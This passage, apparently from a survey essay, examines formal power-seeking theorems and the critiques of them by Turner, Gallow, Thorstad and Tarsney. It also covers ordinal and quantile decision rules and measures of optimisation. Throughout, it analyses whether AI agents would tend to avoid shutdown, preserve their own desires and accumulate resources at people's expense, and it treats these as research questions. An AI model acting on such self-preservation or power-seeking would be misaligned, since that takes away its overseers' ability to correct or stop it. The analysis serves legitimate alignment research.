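We permute such preferences by exchanging the outcomes in every lottery. An agent with the permuted preferences ranks lottery X above lottery Y exactly when the original agent ranks the permuted X above the permuted Y. Suppose the original utilities are 10 for the cherry, 5 for the apple and 0 for the ghost, and we exchange the cherry with the ghost. The original agent prefers a lottery with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of the ghost to a certain apple, because the lottery's expected utility is 6. The new agent prefers the apple, because it values that lottery as the original agent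 values a 60% chance of the ghost and a 40% chance of the cherry, which has an expected utility of only 4.

We get the same result by swapping the utilities of the cherry and the ghost and leaving the lottery alone. By Turner's lemma, this always works. If u represents some coherent preferences, the permuted u represents the permuted preferences, because the expected utility is the same whether we move the probabilities or the utilities.

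Two different utility functions in an orbit cannot represent the same preferences, because they would have to be rescalings of each other, yet they have the same highest and lowest values. The permuted preferences therefore match the permuted utility functions one to one. Whenever gaining power is optimal under a utility function, it is also optimal under the matching preferences, so the same share of each orbit favours gaining power.

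The argument replaces utility functions with orderings of all lotteries. We can recover cardinal utilities from these orderings, so the argument does not show that the theorems need only ordinal utility. The ordering of outcomes alone is enough for the count when the agent can be sure of the final outcome it chooses, but generally not when the results depend on chance.

Suppose that going left gives outcome A for certain and going right gives an equal chance of B or C. Left is better in the two orderings with A at the top, and right is better in the two with A at the bottom. When A is in the middle, the better choice depends on the sizes of the utilities, as in Meir's example. With utilities of 4, 2 and 1 from best to worst, right is better in four of the six orderings. With utilities of 4, 3 and 1, left is better in four.

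The theorems do not cover this case, because an outcome that is certain is not a copy of a fair draw. Even where the symmetry holds, the guarantee requires every goal in the orbit to use the same set of utilities. Suppose left gives a fair draw between A and B, and right gives a fair draw between C and D. Each side contains a copy of the other, so if we permute one set of distinct utilities among the outcomes, left is optimal for exactly as many of the resulting goals as right.

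The left draw dominates in eight of the 24 orderings, and the right draw dominates in another eight. In the remaining eight, one side has the best and worst outcomes and the other has the middle two. If we choose utilities of 10, 2, 1 and 0 when left has the best and worst outcomes, and 10, 9, 2 and 0 when it has the middle two, left wins all eight. Left then wins 16 to 8 overall, although we have not changed any of the orderings. The theorem therefore fails the ordinal test when outcomes are random, because under that test we can relabel each goal's utilities separately.

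### Where the symmetry breaks

The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Turner showed that the tendency disappears if we allow every possible utility function over complete histories of the agent's actions and observations. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions three times, and one of the two options at the first step kills it. Its later actions then have no effect, but they still count as part of the history, so there are four histories in which it dies and four in which it survives. Dying is therefore best in half of all strict orderings of the eight histories.

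If the agent cares only about its observations, the four histories after death count as one. If the four histories in which it survives all look different, surviving is best in 4/5 of the orderings. If the agent instead cares only about the final state, and those four histories end in just two different states, the share falls to 2/3. So we can't tell whether an agent will try to stay alive just from knowing that its preferences over complete histories are coherent.

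Critics objected that the theorems rarely apply when transitions are random. They give no result for the robot at the entrance in the first section. The hall gives access to four rooms, but neither passage leads to any room with certainty, so the hall does not contain a copy of room C. The two passages are not copies of each other either, because swapping rooms cannot turn chances of 30% and 70% into 40% and 60%.

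Turner and colleagues acknowledged that irregular randomness can break the symmetry. Turner later wrote that exact symmetry should not be necessary, since it would be strange if a little noise stopped agents from tending to stay alive. He seems likely to be right in many environments, but the theorems do not prove it. An ordering of outcomes cannot settle the question in general, because even a 1% chance of an outcome far worse than death could outweigh a small gain from staying alive.

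Cycles can cause the same problem even without randomness. Suppose one action leads to a loop of three states and another leads to a hundred states where the agent can stay. A copy of the loop would have to be another three-state loop, and the hundred states contain none, so the theorems do not compare the two actions.

The theorems usually cannot predict whether an agent will take an action it can undo. They may show where the agent will tend to end up, but not which way it will go first, because it could go left and still reach everything on the right. In Turner and colleagues' example of a robot in a room, the result implies that the robot will tend not to stand idle for ever at one particular spot, but it may well pass through it. The theorems are most useful for irreversible choices, such as entering a shutdown state.

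If most goals in an orbit favour state T over state S, and most favour S over state R, it does not follow that most rank all three states in that order, because the two majorities need not consist of the same goals.

### Which goals are plausible?

A count gives every goal in an orbit the same weight, but designers try to specify good goals, a problem that Turner and colleagues raised themselves. A game designer might reward a football-playing agent for scoring, but would never assign the same rewards to random arrangements of the players. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results that rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* is another philosopher's response to such theorems.

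Turner responded by permuting only the weights of a few features that the reward depends on. In one example, a left path leads to two states that both show a triangle, and a right path leads to three states that each show a circle or a star. Counting states gives the right path a share of 3/5. If the reward depends only on shape, the right path's share rises to 2/3, because it leads to two of the three shapes.

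Restricting the goals can also remove the tendency. In another of Turner's examples, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates. The left path leads to points with negative coordinates, and the right path leads to their mirror images. If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. So besides a large number of options, the theorem requires that when a plausible goal favours the smaller set, the relevant permutations turn it into other plausible goals.

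Krakovna and Kramar's set of goals meets this requirement, but they assume that the agent learns one goal and that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. In an online discussion of their work, Turner objected that training does not seem to produce networks that maximise an internal reward function. He regretted the time he had spent on the power-seeking theorems and said he sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong, but still thought the set was useful for considering which goals are consistent with an agent's training.

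Another participant replied that the theorem could still apply to a network that contains nothing resembling a reward function, if the network acts as though it were maximising one. Turner accepted that we can describe almost any behaviour this way after the fact, but he objected to assuming in advance that training would produce such a goal.

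## Working from ranks alone, with chance and over time, 2011–2024

POWER and attainable utility preservation both assume that an agent plans by adding up rewards, so they need cardinal utility. In 2011 the computer scientist Paul Weng proposed a way to plan with rewards that are only ranked. Separately, researchers who study optimisation have argued about whether an ordering of states is enough to measure how strongly something pushes the world in one direction.

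Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem limits both projects. Anyone who wants to rank lotteries from an ordering of outcomes must either give up completeness, transitivity, continuity or independence, or get the sizes of the gaps between outcomes from somewhere else. Someone who ranks lotteries by stochastic dominance, for example, gives up completeness.

### Ranked rewards

In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) imagined a robot crossing hostile ground. Its designers can sort the zones into safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous and very dangerous, but they may not know how many dangerous steps are as bad as one very dangerous step. Weng kept the states, actions and probabilities of an MDP and replaced each numerical reward with a rank.

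If there are only two ranks and the agent collects a reward at every step, any numbers that respect the order give the same best policies, because any two such scales differ only in their zero and unit. With three or more ranks, the choice of numbers can matter, as it did for the robot in the first section.

Weng's planner counts how often a policy yields each rank, giving later steps less weight. The total weight is the same for every policy, so we can divide by it and treat the result as a lottery over ranks. This assumes that getting the best reward half the time is as good as a 50% chance of getting it all the time.

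There are several ways to compare such lotteries without using numbers. An example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows how they differ. It has three policies and nine outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| Policy | Possible outcomes, each with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 |

No policy dominates another, because X has the best chance of a 9, Y has the best chance of at least 6, and only Z is sure to yield at least 3.

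Weng considered a lexicographic rule, which prefers the policy that yields more of the best rank and uses the next rank down to break ties. The rule chooses X. It is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, but it violates continuity. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a 9, with a 1 otherwise, would beat a certain 8. Weng rejected the rule because no amount of a lower reward could make up for losing a little of a higher one.

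### Beating a reference point

Weng wanted a complete and transitive ranking in which adding the same reward to both sides does not change a comparison, and any advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any disadvantage. He proved that every such ranking is equivalent to assigning each rank a number and adding up the numbers, so the sizes of the gaps between ranks matter again.

To obtain them, he introduced a reference point, a fixed lottery over ranks. A policy's value is the probability that a reward drawn from it is at least as good as one drawn independently from the reference. The utility of a rank is then the probability that the reference yields a rank no better than it. The reference could be a single rank, an acceptable route for the robot, or the recorded play of a good human player in a strategy game.

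The choice of reference can determine the result. If the reference always yields 9, X is the best of the three policies, because only X can match it. Y is best if the reference always yields 6, and Z is best if it always yields 3. The rule passes the ordinal test, because relabelling the utilities changes neither the ordering nor the reference. But it requires information that the ordering does not contain, just as optimisation power requires a default distribution. In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng (2012) acknowledged that the rule replaces the problem of choosing numbers with the problem of choosing a reference.

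Weng also suggested using the best policy of an ordinary MDP as the reference, to find a policy more likely to do better in a single run. If we then use the new policy as the reference and repeat the process, we may never finish. For example, among the three policies in the table, Z is the most likely to do better than X, Y is the most likely to do better than Z, and X is the most likely to do better than Y.

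### Policies that beat each other in a circle

Suppose we prefer one policy to another whenever it yields the better outcome more often than not, with independent draws from each. This rule is ordinal, and it can compare any two policies. To compare X with Y, we check the nine equally likely pairs of outcomes. X's 2 and 4 each beat only Y's 1, and its 9 beats all three of Y's outcomes, so X wins five times out of nine. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin, so the rule is not transitive.

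A cycle can also include a lopsided comparison. Weng gives an example with five ranks:

- S yields the middle rank for certain.
- T yields the second-best rank with probability 51% and the worst otherwise.
- U yields the best rank with probability 49% and the second-worst otherwise.

T beats S 51% of the time and S beats U 51% of the time, yet U beats T 74% of the time.

Randomising is one way to solve this problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes maximal lotteries, which draw an option at random, with probabilities set so that no option would beat the one drawn more often than it would lose. Game theory guarantees that such a lottery exists for any finite set of options, because we can treat the comparisons as a game in which two players each pick an option and the better outcome wins. For X, Y and Z, the maximal lottery picks each with probability 1/3. For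 S, T and U, it picks S about 92% of the time and T and U about 4% each.

Planning with pairwise comparisons is harder than ordinary planning. In *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues studied a general theory that gives each pair of outcomes a number for the strength of the preference between them, with counting wins as a special case. They found that the best policy may have to randomise. In *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) showed that finding the best plan without randomising is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. If randomising is allowed, the best plan can be found in polynomial time, but once the agent is partway through it, the rest of the plan may no longer be best.

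Researchers have since applied these rules to training language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use the replies to fit a single score for each answer, which forces the answers into a transitive ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* instead trains towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on a model that scores pairs of answers and can represent cyclic preferences.

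*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward function of an MDP with a preference margin for every pair of state-action combinations. Ordinary rewards are the special case where each margin is the difference between two rewards, so the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. Margins can also form cycles, for example if we compare options on a robot's position, speed and stability and prefer whichever is better on two of the three.

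The newer work makes pairwise rules more practical and can handle cycles, but the cycles remain. It also tends to use more information than an ordering provides, since a margin can reflect how strong a preference is.

### Aiming for a quantile

A quantile rule fixes a probability and gives the highest rank that a policy can reach or exceed with at least that probability. If we require a probability of 1/2, Y is the best policy in the table, because it yields a rank of 6 or higher with probability 2/3. This is the median rule from the first section. If we require only 1/3, X is best, with a rank of 9, and if we require certainty, Z is best, with a rank of 3.

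Such rules are common in practice. Banks use one to measure risk, and Amazon has reported optimising the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that learns to maximise a quantile over ranked final states by trial and error, and tried it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

If we know the transition probabilities, we can calculate the best attainable quantile. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) starts from an ordering of whole histories. A rank's threshold probability is the highest probability with which any policy yields a history at least that good. The best attainable quantile is the highest rank whose threshold probability is at least the required level. Finding a threshold probability is an ordinary planning problem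 in which a history earns 1 if it is at least as good as that rank and 0 otherwise. Threshold probabilities never rise as the rank gets higher, so each calculation can halve the range of possible answers, and 1,000 ranks require at most ten calculations.

For the robot at the entrance in the first section's example, the threshold probability is 100% for rooms A, B and C, 70% for D and 60% for E. If we require 50%, the robot takes the right passage to try for E. If we require 65%, it takes the left passage to try for D, and if we require 90%, it walks into C. The ordering gives no reason to choose one requirement over another.

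Quantile rules also violate independence, which can make an agent abandon its own plan. Weng gives an example with three outcomes, which we can call bad, fair and good. Suppose that the agent wants the highest possible median and that a coin toss decides what happens next. After tails, the outcome is bad with probability 60% and fair with probability 40%. After heads, the agent can choose between two options:

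- Gamble, for a 52% chance of good and a 48% chance of bad.
- Play safe, for a 62% chance of fair and a 38% chance of bad.

Before the toss, a plan to gamble has a 54% chance of a bad outcome, so its median outcome is bad. A plan to play safe has a 49% chance of a bad outcome, so its median is fair. The agent therefore plans to play safe. But if the coin lands heads, the median is good for gambling and fair for playing safe, so the agent gambles.

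The median can be fair or better only if the chance of a bad outcome is at most 50%. Before the toss, tails accounts for 30 percentage points, which leaves 20 for heads. The agent can therefore accept at most a 40% chance of a bad outcome if heads comes up. Once heads has come up, it can accept up to 50%, so the gamble becomes acceptable.

Gilbert and Weng describe three possible responses. The agent can follow whatever plan looks best at each moment, stick to its original plan, or look for a compromise between the two. They chose the second, because an agent that keeps changing its mind may end up with a dominated result.

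Some ordinal rules avoid this problem. If we compare only the worst possible outcomes, or only the best, mixing two options with a third can create a tie but cannot reverse the preference. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching one fixed rank also keeps to its plan, because it is maximising an ordinary expected utility. The agent in the example changes its plan because the rank it aims for rises from fair to good after the toss.

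### Climbing an ordering

The researcher Alex Altair thinks optimisation doesn't need utilities. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he described it as a state moving up an ordering, and gave gradient descent and natural selection as examples. In his view, utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between actions with uncertain results. He had worked only with deterministic systems, which have a single trajectory to examine, and had never needed to attach numbers to the ordering.

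The wiki page *Order-theoretic optimization* presents a similar view, with one ordering for states and another for time. These orderings are enough to tell whether a trajectory is rising, but comparing how strongly two trajectories rise usually requires a probability measure or even a utility function.

Altair used Yudkowsky's bits to measure how much optimisation had taken place, but not to define optimisation. He compared them to length, which measures an object without defining what an object is. One critic replied that most of the difficulty is in finding the right default distribution. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and the score reflects this only if the default distribution already does.

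### Adding utilities to optimisation power

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, seeks a measure that uses utilities. Yudkowsky's score gives the second-best of three outcomes the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and colleagues thought that outcome should score higher when it is almost as good as the best.

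The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, which makes it hard to define optimisation by the rate at which expected utility grows, as Altair once tried to do. If expected utility rises from 1 to 2, it grows by 100%. Adding 9 to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but expected utility then rises from 10 to 11, which is only 10%.

To avoid this problem, MacDermott and colleagues measured every utility from the worst outcome. They then calculated the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took minus the log of that share. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale does not affect the result.

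They rejected this candidate because it depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Suppose the utilities are 0, 1 and 10 and the default makes all three equally likely. The best outcome accounts for 10/11 of the total utility, so achieving it scores 0.14 bits. If we add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the original utilities, measured from the worst outcome, become 1,000, 1,001 and 1,010, and the score for the best outcome rises to 1.58 bits.

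An invented outcome pushes the score towards Yudkowsky's, which is log₂ 3 here, because the real outcomes are all about equally far above the invented one and only their probabilities matter. MacDermott and colleagues were wrong to claim that it could make the score arbitrarily low, but their objection still holds, because an impossible outcome should not affect the score at all. The candidate also fails the case that motivated it, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the second-best of three strictly ranked outcomes always scores 0 bits.

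Another candidate came from John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected length of a message that describes the outcome. We assign each outcome x a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x). In an efficient code, the description of x is then

log₂ Z − u(x) bits long,

where Z is the sum of 2 to the power u over all outcomes. Since Z is the same for every action, an action that raises expected utility by 2 saves exactly 2 bits. If we multiply all utilities by ten, it saves 20. MacDermott and colleagues concluded that these bits are just units of utility under another name.

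### What a measure with utilities must look like

They then set out formally what they wanted. The score could depend on the default distribution p, the distribution pₐ that results from action a, and the utility function u. It had to satisfy six conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
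- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- It is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
- An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities of picking them.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, and in particular not just a restatement of expected utility. But the six formal conditions together rule out almost everything except such restatements.

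By the averaging condition, an action's score is the expected value of some number f(x) attached to each outcome. So f acts as a utility function. An action with higher expected utility must also have a higher score, so f and u rank all lotteries in the same way. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, f can then differ from u only in its zero and unit, so f = c·u + b with c positive. The score must be zero when expected utility stays at its default level, which fixes b. This leaves

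score = c·(expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p).

The number c may depend on p and u, and it must shrink in proportion when we scale up the utilities. The score is therefore the gain in expected utility, measured in some unit.

This is an impossibility result only if we accept that such a score is uninteresting. It also leaves the choice of unit open. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst utility means an imaginary terrible outcome can push the score towards zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default avoids this, but the score is undefined when the default outcome is certain.

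The fifth condition excludes measures based on an ordering from the start, so the result does not count against them. As the first section showed, two utility functions with the same ordering can rank lotteries differently by expected utility, so no ordinal measure can always match both. Yudkowsky's score fails this condition. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a fair draw between the best and the worst has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits.

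The fifth condition is also debatable. One reader pointed out that a menial job may bring in more money than a robbery, even though getting away with a robbery is harder. A measure of difficulty should score the robbery higher. The reply was that we might want to credit only useful optimisation.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, suggested a measure that relaxes the averaging condition. It asks how far we would have to change the default distribution to do at least as well as the action does. For actions that raise expected utility, the score is the smallest value of

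Σ p(x)·log₂(p(x)/p′(x))

over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least that of pₐ. A similar formula gives negative scores to actions that lower it.

Suppose the chance of success is 50% if the agent does nothing, and an action raises it to 90%. The action's score is 0.74 bits. If the agent takes this action half the time and otherwise does nothing, the chance of success is 70%. The averaging condition requires a score of 0.37 bits, but the formula gives 0.13. The formula also gives an infinite score to an action that guarantees success. If we swap p and p′, that action scores 1 bit, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure.

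Garrabrant's proposal uses utilities only to rank lotteries, but such a ranking already contains cardinal information.

### Ranking whole trajectories

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, an essay from the 2024 AI Safety Camp, doubts that Altair's approach can get very far. It accepts that we can describe gas spreading through a container as optimisation, with higher-entropy states ranked higher, even though no part of the gas is the optimiser. It objects to comparing agents by placing each one in the same environment and seeing how far up the ordering the environment moves.

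According to the essay, it isn't clear what it means to maximise an ordering over time, even without chance. If we look at the state after a fixed number of steps, we have to choose the number. If we wait until the trajectory settles, we need a test for whether it has. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude an agent that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. If we divide the trajectory into episodes, we have to decide how to divide it and how to rank each episode.

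Numerical rewards do not remove these choices. A planner that adds up rewards also needs a horizon or a discount factor, and changing it can change the best policy. Altair replies, in a footnote included in the essay, that he never combines states across a trajectory, because how good the later states are makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent values remembering something, its memory is part of the final state. This works when the ordering covers everything that matters at the end. If an earlier pleasure matters even though it leaves no trace, we need an ordering of histories, such as the one Gilbert, Weng and Xu assume.

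The essay then considers numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the worst up, and averaging the numbers. It calls this an "unjustified hack", comparable to assuming that all possibilities are equally likely when we have no idea of their probabilities. Weng showed that using evenly spaced rewards amounts to maximising the chance of beating a rank drawn uniformly at random. This gives even spacing a meaning, but it also supports the essay's complaint, because we still have to justify the uniform draw.

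It also makes the result depend on irrelevant states. With ranks from 1 to 5, the left and right passages in the first section's example tie at 3.4. If we add a room that ranks between D and E and that neither passage leads to, E moves up to rank 6. The right passage then scores 4 and the left still scores 3.4, although the robot's options have not changed.

According to the essay, the only remaining way to combine the ranks is to pick a quantile, such as the minimum, the median or the maximum. We can read X, Y and Z as trajectories through three states each. X has the highest maximum, Y the highest median and Z the highest minimum, but if we number the states and average the numbers, all three tie at 5. The essay notes that a high quantile favours an agent that reaches a peak once, while a low one favours an agent that keeps the state from getting too bad.

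Quantiles are the natural choice for summarising a trajectory by the rank of one of its states, ignoring when each state occurred. Dominance, the lexicographic rule and pairwise comparison order trajectories without such a summary, using only the ranking of the states, although each has a drawback.

The essay's main complaint is about chance. It claims that an ordering alone cannot compare an agent that achieves the best or third-best state, each with probability 0.5, with an agent that achieves the second-best or fourth-best. This is too strong, because the first agent's lottery dominates if the second agent achieves the second-best state with probability at most 0.5. If that probability is higher, neither lottery dominates, and the essay is right that the comparison needs more than an ordering.

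To fix this, the essay proposes converting the ordering into bits. We let a reference agent act in the environment, use the results as the default distribution, and add up the optimisation power of the states over time. But each agent is then simply maximising a reward, which the essay gives as a reason to doubt that ordinal optimisation is a useful concept.

Yudkowsky also takes a logarithm to convert the ordering to bits, an unexplained choice that the ordering itself doesn't determine. If the default makes all five rooms equally likely, the right passage scores 1.39 bits on average and the left one 1.02. Weng's rule, with the same distribution as the reference point, makes the passages tie. The logarithm is the only difference between the two calculations.

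The essay discusses only one formal measure of power, optimisation power. Its objections don't affect empowerment, which doesn't rank outcomes. They would apply to POWER if we replaced its rewards with ranks, because POWER adds up rewards over time and averages them over chance. They are weaker against threshold probabilities, which don't require summing ranks or choosing between undominated lotteries.

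The essay ends by suggesting that researchers look for conditions under which an ordering of states gives at least an approximate ordering of trajectories. Dominance gives a partial ordering of trajectories. Suppose two trajectories of n steps pass through 2n different, strictly ranked states, and every way of dividing the states between them is equally likely. If we ignore timing, the probability that one trajectory dominates the other is 2/(n + 1), which is 50% for three-step trajectories and about 18% for ten-step ones.

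## Ranking power without assuming goals, 2024–2026

The power-seeking theorems concern how many permuted goals favour keeping options open. In 2024 two philosophers asked how much we can learn from such results about what an agent will do. A third philosopher then looked for definitions of power under which agents with almost any goals would tend to seek it.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He points out that power could be useful for Sia to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and might fail.

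To study what Sia is likely to do, Gallow gives each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies her desires. The numbers are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. Sia then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Gallow describes the worlds in enough detail to include what Sia chose, so two options never lead to the same world. She might therefore rather keep calculating digits of π than take a break to seize resources.

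In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent random numbers, with weights that add up to zero. Because each number's distribution is symmetric around the same average, the difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. If the numbers all follow the same normal distribution, she tends to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a single world for certain and two others each give a fair draw between two worlds. She picks the first about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32% of the time. The value of a fair draw is the average of two random numbers, which varies less than a single number and so is less often the highest.

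Gallow finds two more tendencies when Sia makes several choices in a row. She tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. If she is offered ten prizes one at a time and must take the last if she refuses the rest, she refuses the first 90% of the time, because it is her favourite only 10% of the time. She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she is sure to pick the first. She keeps them two thirds of the time if all the worlds' numbers follow the same distribution, because keeping them lets her choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leaves her only one.

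An agent that tends to keep its choices open may still risk its life. In another example, Sia can stop and be safe or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. If there are at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin by playing. If she were equally likely to adopt any plan, she would probably risk her life. Gallow also doubts that eliminating humanity would leave Sia with more choices, since other agents tend to force more decisions on her.

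Whether Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options depends on how her utilities are spaced. Suppose she compares a certain outcome with a coin flip between two others, and the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. She prefers each option half the time. Squaring the utilities doesn't change how she ranks the three outcomes, but she then prefers the certain outcome only about 46% of the time. Gallow's symmetry condition rules out the squared utilities, so his result requires information that an ordering does not contain.

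The independence condition is easier to dispute. If Sia wants digits of π, two worlds in which she calculates a trillion digits should be about equally good for her, even if she disabled her off-switch in only one of them. In Gallow's model, the values of these two worlds are independent, which removes the connection between means and ends that instrumental convergence relies on. We can allow for desires about means without assuming that they matter as much as desires about results.

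### How much power would an agent seek?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how strongly AI agents would seek power. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He concludes that any argument that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity must show that they would seek power almost regardless of the harm to people.

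Turner and colleagues' theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent might do either in order to help people. The further claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture in their paper, not a theorem, as Thorstad points out.

Thorstad also describes a problem with counting states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most permuted reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if we accept this conclusion, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we reject it because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can no longer rely on counting states to show that agents avoid shutdown.

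The best answer is to count only differences that an agent might plausibly care about. Turner's later version can do this, because it permutes the weights of a few features instead of the rewards of states. Dreamland's states differ in very few features, whereas the states that an agent can reach in the outside world differ in many. But the result then depends on which features we choose, and choosing them requires an assumption about goals.

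Thorstad's third criticism is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

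This is a good objection to treating every permutation as equally likely, but it is weaker against Krakovna and Kramar's version, which permutes only the rewards of states the agent never met in training. Whether good behaviour in training carries over to such states is an empirical question. Thorstad expects capable systems to generalise well, partly because language models show moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But a system's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do given the opportunity.

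Thorstad's 2024 paper also examined a model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. The model divides the universe into regions and adds up the agent's utility across them. An agent that is indifferent to a region will take its resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region will still take them if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. This comparison requires cardinal utility. Thorstad objects that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that even then the agent would rebuild the region to suit its own preferences rather than leave it alone.

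### Power as a set of lotteries

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is partly a response to both critics. It examines whether power is useful for most goals if we assume as little as possible about them. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points in the tree, and chance determines it at others. Each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and utility depends only on the outcome, so there are no rewards to add up over time. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice and produces a lottery over outcomes. The agent can randomise between strategies, so any mixture of available lotteries is available too.

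We can then compare situations by the lotteries they offer. In the first section's example, the robot in the hall can choose either passage or randomise between them. From the entrance it can do all this and also walk into room C, so the entrance offers a larger set of lotteries.

Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Permuting the utilities among the outcomes does not change how likely they are.
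- Every region of possible utility functions that has a positive volume has a positive probability.
- The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

His results have to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, and unlike Gallow, he does not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. He calls a ranking of trees weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two trees as the lower. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. An agent that finds two trees equally good picks one at random.

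The table lists his four ways to say that one tree gives more power than another, and the strength of convergence he claims for each.

| Relation | What the first tree must offer | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery in the second tree, and at least one more | strict |
| Interiority | every lottery in the second tree, and every lottery close to one of them | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion, after we permute the outcomes in the second tree | weak |
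| Permuted interiority | interiority, after we permute the outcomes in the second tree | strict |

### Why more options attract a random agent

An agent is never worse off with the larger set, because it can still choose anything in the smaller one. Strict convergence also requires that some agents benefit. If a lottery is in the larger set but not the smaller one, a flat boundary can separate it from the smaller set, because the smaller set is closed and contains all mixtures of its members. That boundary defines a utility function under which the new lottery is better than everything in the smaller set. The same is true of all sufficiently similar utility functions, which together have positive probability.

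Convergence isn't absolute here because the extra options may be useless to a particular agent. If one tree offers a choice between A and B and another also offers C, agents that like C best prefer the second tree, and the rest are indifferent between the trees. If no two outcomes tie in utility and indifferent agents pick a tree at random, a random agent chooses the second tree two thirds of the time.

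Tarsney uses inclusion to explain why survival and information are useful. A destroyed agent is left with one lottery, which it could also have had by surviving and doing nothing. An agent that gets free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. Both arguments are idealised, since getting information usually takes time or resources, and an idle agent may affect the world differently from a destroyed one.

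Because of interiority, every agent with a preference has a reason to choose the larger set. The agent can start with its favourite lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is still in the larger set and has a higher expected utility. Money or computing power might have roughly this effect if they make an agent better at achieving whatever it wants.

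Gallow warned that one can easily make power valuable by definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, it is valuable only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also imply an agent may accept a cost or risk to gain power.

Suppose an agent can either take a lottery that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3 or gamble on getting a tree. In the tree, it picks one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, and the others have 1/5 each. If the gamble fails, it gets its worst outcome. The tree is superior by interiority, so every agent with a preference will gamble if the probability of failure is low enough. An agent with utilities of 0, 0.01 and 1 accepts a probability of failure of up to 44%, while an agent with utilities of 0, 0.99 and 1 accepts at most 17%, although the two may rank the outcomes in the same order.

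Inclusion and interiority rarely apply to real choices, because most actions close off some possibilities. They never apply if we describe outcomes as finely as Gallow does, since two options that cannot lead to the same outcome have no lottery in common. Tarsney's agent must therefore treat some outcomes reached by different routes as the same.

### Permuting the outcomes
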